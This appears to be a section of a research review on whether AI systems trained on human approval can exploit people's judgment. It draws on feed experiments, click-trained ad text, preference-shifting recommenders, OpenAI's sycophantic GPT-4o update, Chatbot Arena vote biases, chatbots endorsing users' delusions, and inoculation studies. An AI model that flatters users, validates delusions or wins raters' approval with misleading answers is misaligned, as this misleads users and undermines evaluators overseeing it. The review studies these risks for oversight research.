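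Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to re-rank feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down some people's feeds and added more such posts to other people's feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on three platforms around the 2024 US presidential election. Some promoted constructive posts or posts that supporters of both parties might value, and another added news from a range of credible sources. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned people to either X's own ranked feed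 or its chronological one.

| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi: fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party | Not significant |
| Piccardi: more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder | Not significant |
| Stray: five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X |
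| Gauthier: ranked feed switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Policy views 0.12 SD more conservative, no effect on hostility between parties | Engagement up 0.14 SD |
| Gauthier: ranked feed switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Not significant | Not significant |

The degrees are on a 100-point scale of warmth toward a party, so these effects are small. They are also much smaller than the opinion shifts in the persuasion trials, although feelings about a party are probably harder to change than views on an issue. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted a new ranking for everyone, partly because their extension couldn't change feeds on phones.

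Stray and colleagues recount other large experiments that had no detectable effect on political polarization. Before the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some users chronological feeds. In related experiments, they reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements. The result for reshares is notable because Facebook's own staff had blamed reshares for much of the harm from the 2018 formula. Removing harmful posts may improve people's feeds without changing their beliefs.

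Gauthier and colleagues offer a partial explanation for these null results. People who switched to X's ranked feed began following more conservative political activists. People who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so much of what they saw stayed the same. Turning an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo the effects of turning it on. But the two groups in this comparison had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and they may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Switching in either direction also had no effect on hostility between parties, which agrees with Meta's results. The immediate change in feelings that Milli and colleagues found after single tweets may not add up to a lasting one.

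Stray and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how thoroughly these systems search for what holds attention. Their rankings increased the time people spent on X by about 20 seconds a day, a gain X already had strong commercial reasons to find. Users with the altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences (0.04 SD), mainly because of the versions that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The platforms' usual feeds were therefore not the most absorbing possible, and users did not clearly rate them worse than the altered ones.

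It is also unclear whether hostility makes posts more engaging. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, where the ranking favored angry political tweets. Both could be right, because the ranking selects posts partly by predicted engagement. A moderate post may have to be unusually interesting to get into the feed, while a hostile one may get in without being otherwise interesting.

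### Attention and judgment

Success in capturing attention is weak evidence that a system could win undeserved approval from a person who is trying to judge its work. Someone can linger on an infuriating post without thinking it is true, useful or worth promoting. An evaluator, who is asked for a verdict, can likewise read a report with interest and then reject it.

The distinction is less clear when people judge quickly. Milli and colleagues discuss a theory that systems trained on reflexive behavior will learn the biases of fast, intuitive thinking. A rater comparing hundreds of answers may rely on the same intuitions, which could favor a striking answer. Feeds support the weak claim to that extent, but they provide little evidence for the strong one, because hardly anyone scrolls as carefully as a safety review requires.

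### A language model trained on clicks

Feeds select from what people have written, whereas a language model can write something new to attract attention. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein said he sometimes scrolled through Twitter for two hours even though it only rearranged existing content. He feared he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated for his particular brain. This was a personal worry, not a finding, but Meta has tested a modest version of the idea with advertisements.

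Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the company trained the model behind it on clicks:

1. They collected past advertisements that had run with several texts but the same image, title and audience. In each pair, they treated the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one.
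2. They trained a reward model on these pairs, as in RLHF.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 7 billion parameters against the reward model. Besides the usual penalty for drifting, they added one for length, because the model otherwise tended to write text that was too long.

Meta then tested the new model, AdLlama, on real users for ten weeks in early 2024. The company randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%.

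This is good evidence that optimizing text against a model of people can change what real people do, even after a single round of training on old data. As with the steering games and the persuasion trials, the gain transferred from the model to people. But some of the gain may not come from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their text. Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best, so giving it more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. Advertisers also filtered the model's output, since they had to approve every suggestion before users saw it.

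The extra clicks weren't necessarily mistakes either. A new description of a bookshop might get more clicks because it is clearer to people who want books, or because it exaggerates and attracts people who leave disappointed. Jiang and colleagues regard purchases as the real goal but used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. Even purchases would be an imperfect reference judgment, since people regret some of them. A headline can also get fewer clicks once readers learn that it misleads, so a gain over ten weeks may not last.

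### Recommenders that change what people want

A system could also increase engagement by changing its users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them react more strongly. A system that optimizes for engagement over many steps therefore gains by moving people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, while one that optimizes only for the next click does not.

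Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. They represented a user's preferences as a vector u and an item as a vector x. The item's engagement value was uᵀx, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. After each choice, users' preferences shifted toward ones they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users whose preferences lay in some regions also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

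The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They treated the last set as an approximation of how people would change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
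|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimizes over many steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimizes over many steps, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving people toward one region of preferences. By either of the other two standards, their eventual choices had no value or negative value. Even the short-sighted system caused some of this drift, though it had no incentive to. A penalty for departing from the two reference points prevented most of the drift but reduced engagement somewhat. Companies can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from past choices. A penalty based on its estimates still worked in the simulation.

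These results show that the incentive can produce the behavior, but not that it has done so on any real platform. The researchers chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on the incentive, and they say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to an observed case, since X's feed changed people's policy views and the accounts they followed. But the feed may have done this simply because it showed more conservative posts. Nothing in the experiment indicates that it changed people's views because the new views made them easier to engage. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a short-sighted recommender and others a long-term one, then checking whether the second group's preferences shifted toward those that produce more engagement.

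### What to compare a feed with

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell what a feed has caused. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) describes data from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, showing that articles on divisive topics had risen on Facebook since the formula changed. We would expect this if the new formula rewarded arguments. But news events, publishers' tactics and the public mood also changed that year, and nobody can observe the same year with the old formula.

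Randomized experiments solve this problem for individual users but miss part of the effect. If a ranking encourages politicians to write angrier posts, those posts also reach the control group, so comparing the two groups doesn't capture the change. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for some whole countries or communities and not others. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because past recommendations influenced whom people follow and what those accounts write.

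A good comparison group can show that a system changed people's behavior, but not that they made a mistake. Meta's experiment showed that AdLlama's text caused more clicks. The company could have found out whether the extra clicks were mistakes by asking a random sample of people in both groups a week later whether they were glad they had clicked.

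## Deployed systems: chatbots tuned and ranked by users' votes

A user who votes on a chatbot's answer is judging it, unlike a user who clicks on something in a feed. Companies have trained models on these votes and used them to decide which models to release, so the results are more direct evidence about human evaluators than results from feeds.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

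The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a fuller explanation. In the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI scores each response on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

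An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 8. If user ratings count 0.4 times as much as the primary signal, the honest reply wins 10 to 9.2. If another change raises that weight to 0.8, the flattering reply wins 12.4 to 12, though neither change alone would have caused the problem.

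OpenAI's first account describes the ratings as a normal part of training, while its second describes them as an addition in this update. If OpenAI had already used them without trouble, how much weight it gave them may have mattered more than whether it used them.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. The company then gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

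The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal. If users overrate flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers had a different standard because they knew OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy.

This episode is direct evidence that a company can train on real users' votes, see good results and release a model that it soon regards as a failure. It also fits what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. It is weaker evidence that the votes caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, as we might expect from a personalized exploit, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The problem became obvious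 within days, so the episode supports only the weak claim about human judgment.

OpenAI said afterward that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in feedback, which is closer to asking the same person to judge again later. It did not say in either account that it would stop training on users' ratings.

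### How Chatbot Arena scores models

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Users compare replies from two chatbots without being told which ones they are, and can declare a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) explains that the site scores chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models commonly use. The formula gives a chatbot more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and it can rank two chatbots that have never been compared directly if they have faced the same opponents. The site reports scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

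To separate style from content, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, measured the relative difference between the two answers, so 20 tokens matter more between short answers than between long ones. For answers A and B, the model becomes

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

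where each β is a model's score before conversion to the chess-like scale, each z is a difference in style and each γ shows how much that difference affects votes. The value of γ was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the formatting features. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, an answer that is one unit longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time. One more unit of headers, lists or bold text raises the chance to less than 51%.

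The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These shifts don't prove that voters made mistakes, because longer answers can be better. For example, LMSYS says that an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and more accurate. Correcting for length could then remove some of the credit for real quality.

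Users' votes also vary with the tone of a reply. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%, though these figures don't adjust for differences in the models' quality. Emojis had almost no effect after the researchers accounted for tone and formatting. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and vote for it when it does. This is a real preference, so a model that learns to satisfy it hasn't exploited anyone.

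Factual errors provide a clearer standard. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When accuracy was rated separately from other qualities, language models became better judges, especially of facts, but crowd workers' ratings didn't improve significantly. Asking people to consider accuracy may not help if they lack the time or knowledge to check it.

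Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data, analyzed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer misreported what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% figure is hard to believe as a measure of the whole site, since random voting would produce about 50% disagreement if there were no ties. The site's founders had also found good agreement between its voters and expert raters. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are unreliable, but the answer about Dorothy was clearly wrong.

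### Meta's specially tuned entry

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its head of generative AI announced in a post, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the site. That score put it in second place. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

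LMArena, the site's current operator, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the rules didn't specifically forbid customized entries, and the model's name on the site included "Experimental". But readers weren't told that its score didn't apply to the model they could download.

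Longer answers and tidier formatting can't account for most of the gap between the two versions, because correcting for style moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. The rest might be due to a friendlier tone, since the experimental version also fell when Chen and colleagues corrected for sentiment, or to answers that voters had good reason to prefer.

A small difference in score can also separate models by many places in the ranking, as The Decoder notes. The released model did better on standard tests, ranking 15th of the 101 models in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* when it came out. The two rankings cover different sets of models, but the comparison suggests that the tuning changed Maverick's appeal to voters more than its ability. To call the gain an exploit, we'd also need to know whether the voters would have changed their minds after checking the answers.

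### Choosing the best of many private versions

Companies can also gain votes by entering many versions of a model and releasing the most popular one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main site shortly before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of individual answers. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals.

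Selecting the highest score favors lucky models as well as good ones. To show this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so this difference is unsurprising. With such errors, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would land a little over 20 points above their true score on average. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

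Singh and colleagues estimated larger gains in their simulations. One part of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 from testing 20. Testing more versions should increase the gain, so the two estimates can't both be right for the same spread of quality. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It calculates that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived.

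LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. It also argues that any significant lasting gain must come from a real improvement in the model, but this assumes that voters judge quality correctly. If one version wins because people like its confident tone, new voters will probably like that tone too, so fresh votes will preserve the gain, just as fresh ratings in approval training preserve exploits that raters don't notice.

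In another exchange about the study, LMArena said it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison replied that companies could still test dozens of versions and choose the highest scorer, which would encourage them to design models for the ranking. LMArena later promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The new votes should correct for lucky scores, but they won't correct for tastes that voters share.

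Singh and colleagues also tested whether data from the site helps developers tailor models to it. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, using different shares of data from the site's contests.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style requests | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
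| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The extra wins came without any improvement in general knowledge, although learning to handle the kinds of request people make is useful. LMArena objects that a language model judged these contests instead of people. This is a serious limitation, because Alazraki and colleagues found that text optimized for a language-model judge could score better without impressing human annotators at all.

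The advantage of polished answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones is the strongest candidate for an exploit among the gains in these records, since readers would presumably object if they knew the facts. Gains due to luck are measurement error, so they aren't evidence about people's judgment. Some preferences are harmless even when unrelated to accuracy. A person who prefers a quick answer isn't making a mistake, for example, though another ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

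### Reports of delusions and dependence

Some chatbot users have come to believe false and grandiose things about themselves or the AI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Such stories show that a chatbot can take part in someone's delusion, but not how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused the delusion.

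*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, estimates how often conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The researchers used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations without reading them. Of these three risks, distorted beliefs most often reached a severe level, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

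In some conversations, the chatbot endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, people asked what to say to a romantic partner, received exact wording and instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next message. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges. A few users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

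These rates measure risk, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterward. Even so, a low rate can affect many people. If one conversation in 2,000 carried such a risk and a service handled 100 million conversations a day, 50,000 conversations a day would carry it.

Users rated the flagged conversations better than average, so a company that trained on those votes without correction could reinforce the behavior. These ratings are less clearly mistakes than approving a false proof is, because some people may really want to defer to someone else, as the researchers acknowledge.

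### Training, coincidence and illness

Three explanations for these cases are easy to confuse. Training may have selected replies that encourage delusions. Some people may have become ill for unrelated reasons while using a chatbot. Others may have already been ill and sought out conversations that fitted their beliefs.

With so many users, coincidence alone would produce many cases of psychosis. If one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, then 100,000 of 500 million users would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Many of these people would probably discuss their beliefs with a chatbot.

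The researchers found that vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations with potential to distort their beliefs or actions. Illness may lead people into such conversations, chatbots may do more harm to people who are already vulnerable, or both. We can't tell which from records of conversations without information about people's health beforehand.

According to TechYes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, some of the reported delusions began before OpenAI's April 2025 update, so that update can't have started them. Earlier versions might still have contributed, since developers were already training chatbots on human feedback.

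*Who's in Charge?* reports that the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. The trend comes only from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, and the kind of person who gives feedback may have changed. People may also have come to trust chatbots more and bring them more personal problems.

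Their test of a reward model avoided this problem because it didn't depend on who was using the chatbot. They gave the model invented requests, each with alternative responses. The model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would therefore not reliably discourage such responses, and might sometimes encourage them. The result doesn't show that this happened in Claude, whose developers also use other training signals.

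OpenAI's withdrawn update is stronger evidence that changes in training can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, because the chatbot's behavior changed within days, too quickly for a gradual shift in its users to explain. That doesn't show that the update made anyone ill. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to more and less sycophantic versions and follow them over time, and it would be hard to justify giving vulnerable people the more sycophantic one.

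*Who's in Charge?* reports that, as of January 2026, human feedback still played a central role in the later stages of training, although developers also used artificial examples based on written principles. Much of this human feedback may come from paid raters rather than users' votes.

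## Whether people adapt and exploits wear out

An image classifier stays the same while someone attacks it, so an altered photograph that fools it once will keep fooling it. But a rater who approves the bridge summary and later hears about the corroded bearing will look for omissions next time, and may warn her colleagues. If evaluators generally adapt in this way, an exploit of human judgment would stop working soon after a system began to use it, and the comparison with classifiers would be misleading.

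People and machine judges differ less in their ability to adapt than it might seem. Developers can retrain machine judges, and one attack on reward models stopped working after the models had trained on about 1,000 examples of it. People don't learn from their mistakes if nobody points them out. The useful questions are whether people can learn to resist a misleading technique, how long the lesson lasts, and whether a system can find a new technique sooner. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from research on misinformation.

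### Inoculation

Like a vaccine, psychological inoculation prepares people to resist a misleading technique before they meet it. Trainers warn people that someone may try to mislead them, then show them a weakened, harmless example of the technique and explain what is wrong with it.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos of this kind, covering emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six experiments, more than 6,400 people watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then judged ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative or neutral version.

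In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations (SD). Gains in telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones were smaller, at 0.10 to 0.32 SD, and the smallest, from the scapegoating video, wasn't statistically significant. A rater's job is closer to this second, harder task, because she has to reject bad work but doesn't need to name the technique it uses.

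The researchers also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some of these viewers answered a single question about which technique a headline used. They did better than people who hadn't seen a video. If half of them would have answered correctly without seeing a video, the gain was about 4 or 5 percentage points, just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worth having.

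People who can spot a technique when asked about it may not notice it unprompted. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found little benefit. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) found a larger benefit among 2,430 people in the UK. In a simulated feed, inoculation reduced their engagement with real misinformation posts more than labeling posts as false did. Evaluators are somewhere between being asked about a technique and having to notice it unprompted, since they know to look for faults but not which ones.

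### How quickly the lesson fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how long inoculation lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people. One experiment used a written message about climate change. People who didn't read it lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet from 84% to 80% after seeing a misleading petition. Among people who read the message before seeing the same petition, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

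Other participants saw the petition about one week or four weeks after the message. The researchers ran similar tests with *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation, and with the video on emotional language. Some people received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the advantage over a control group, in standard deviations (SD).

| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
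|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video, final experiment | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The written message lost about half its effect in eight days and then faded more slowly, as memories usually do. Its effect may have lasted better than the game's because people only had to remember the answer to one claim, rather than the six general techniques taught in the game. According to the paper's abstract, the effect of the videos can last a month, as it did in the final experiment, but according to the discussion section, it loses significance within two weeks.

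People's memory predicted their resistance better than their motivation to resist did. The most effective video booster explained again how to spot emotional language, while one that only reminded people of the threat did little better than no booster. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* likewise attributes its players' improvement to knowledge of persuasion rather than to a feeling of threat. Telling raters that an AI might be trying to mislead them will therefore probably help much less than showing them how it does so, and they will need reminders.

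### Better judgment or more suspicion

Training can also make people reject false claims by making them suspicious of everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argue in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, mostly have this effect. Earlier studies had found that players rated false posts as less reliable after a game, but players who had only become more skeptical of all posts would do the same.

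Signal detection theory separates better discrimination from greater suspicion. It assumes that posts vary in how true they seem to a reader, and that true posts seem truer on average than false ones, with some overlap. The reader accepts every post that seems true enough to pass a cut-off. Better discrimination means less overlap, and greater suspicion means a higher cut-off.

The next table shows a hypothetical reader who uses three different cut-offs but never gets better at telling true posts from false ones. The table assumes that the reader's impressions of true posts and of false posts follow bell curves of the same width.

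| Cut-off | True posts accepted | False posts accepted | Difference | Area under the curve | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 95% | 71% | 24 points | 0.78 | −0.96 |
| Low | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.78 | −0.45 |
| High | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 0.78 | +0.45 |

Plotting the share of true posts accepted against the share of false posts accepted, for every possible cut-off, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the chance that a random true post seems truer to the reader than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measure bias with the formula

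B″ = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF],

where H is the share of true posts accepted and F is the false positive rate. It runs from −1 for a reader who accepts nearly everything to +1 for one who rejects nearly everything.

The table also shows why comparing average judgments of true and false posts isn't enough. The difference grows from 24 points in the first row to 40 in the second, although the reader's ability hasn't changed. Higham and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake such a change for better judgment. The video experiments used a difference of this kind as their main measure, so their results alone can't rule out this mistake.

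Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from five papers. In one experiment, the area under the curve for 96 *Bad News* players went from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, while their bias rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Neither measure changed significantly for people who played Tetris. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, the area did rise, from 0.88 to 0.91. But that study had only two true posts, about Brexit and Donald Trump's plan for a border wall, and both were so well known that even very suspicious players were unlikely to doubt them.

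Four teams of students later repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true posts. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that belief in true posts fell as much or almost as much as belief in false ones.

The main reply is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes the meta-analysis as a direct rebuttal based on about four times as many studies. Lewandowsky and van der Linden, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had also worked on the inoculation videos.

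The critics have since published another null result, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). It followed up an Indian study in which the game had clearly improved discrimination. The critics suspected that the headlines people judged after the game were easier than the ones they had judged before it, so they swapped the two sets for half of their 150 participants. Discrimination didn't improve, whichever set came first.

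The two sides may partly disagree about how large the effect is. An analysis of 37,025 people can detect an improvement that a study of 150 would miss, and Seabrooke and colleagues doubt that such small gains matter. Even the rise from 0.88 to 0.91, taken at face value, means players would rank a true post above a false one only three more times in a hundred. The meta-analysis is good evidence that inoculation does more than make people distrustful, but neither side's results suggest a short game would turn a poor judge into a good one.

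More suspicion can still be useful in oversight. Suppose 95 of every 100 outputs are sound and 5 are faulty. A reviewer who moves from the second row of the table to the third will stop one more faulty output and reject 19 more sound ones. That is a bad trade for everyday chatbot replies but perhaps a good one for changes to a power grid. Developers can make reviewers more suspicious without any training, by telling them to be stricter. But this doesn't help approval training based on comparisons, because a rater who trusts both answers less still has to choose one.

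### Practice with feedback

Practice with corrections seems to improve discrimination more reliably than explanations alone. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), 191 people played *Bad News* and then judged 12 new posts. Half learned after each post whether it was real and which manipulation technique it used, if any. A week later, everyone judged another 12 posts, which they had seen before the game but never received feedback on.

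Compared with people who only played the game, those who also received feedback rated false posts as less reliable (by 0.56 SD) and real ones as more reliable (by 1.03 SD). General suspicion would have lowered both ratings. The feedback group's ratings also varied less, which suggests that the benefit wasn't confined to a few quick learners. But only three of the 12 posts were real. When the researchers added feedback to the public versions of two games, players also got better at telling real content from false, though the researchers couldn't assign players at random. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains in *Bad News* negligible.

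Seabrooke and colleagues also suggest why teaching rules may not work well. Reputable newspapers use polarizing language too, so a rule against it will flag sound articles as well as false ones. Many signs that an AI's answer might be misleading, such as confidence and a neat layout, also appear in many good answers. People might learn differences that nobody can state as a rule if they judge many examples and are told after each one whether they were right.

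In an earlier experiment by Seabrooke and others, the closest test on AI output, this kind of practice markedly improved people's ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. But recognizing a generated face is quite different from finding the flaw in a generated argument. A more relevant experiment would give raters misleading answers with known flaws, tell them which of their verdicts were wrong, and then test them on answers from a model trained against their improved judgment.

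### Tricks that lose their force

Advertisers use the term "wear-out" for the drop in response when people have seen an advertisement too often. Headlines that promise more than the article delivers can lose clicks for a similar reason. But people may stop responding because they are bored or because they have learned not to trust the message. If they are only bored, a new wording may win them back. Language models make new wordings easy to produce, as Meta's advertising tool illustrates, so wear-out may offer less protection than it did when people had to write every replacement.

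People showed some sign of adapting in the persuasion trials. When Claude argued for wrong answers in a quiz, its influence weakened over the ten questions. The quiz takers may have been learning to distrust that particular adviser, which would not necessarily help them against another one.

The political effects of conversations with AI had mostly faded months later, but people may have forgotten the arguments without learning to resist them, and could be just as easy to persuade again. The fading also comes too late to help approval training, which uses the verdict a rater gives at the time. A developer could benefit from it by asking raters for a second verdict some weeks later, before acting on anything important.

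### When adaptation protects oversight

People can learn from a mistake only if they find out about it. Someone who lets a chatbot talk them out of a booking may never realize it was a mistake. An evaluator who approves a flawed safety argument may not be corrected until the system fails. If experts review the argument and miss the flaw too, they will confirm her mistake.

For people to adapt, the same exploit also has to recur in a form they recognize. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) found that *Bad News* made people more resistant to viral posts that used the techniques it teaches. But the signal detection results that Seabrooke and colleagues list for that paper's first experiment show almost no gain in discrimination (0.02 SD) and a clear rise in suspicion (0.37 SD). If lessons carry over poorly even between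 posts that use familiar techniques, they may help little against a new technique. Exploits fitted to one person are even harder to learn from, because one rater's warning may not describe what the next rater will see.

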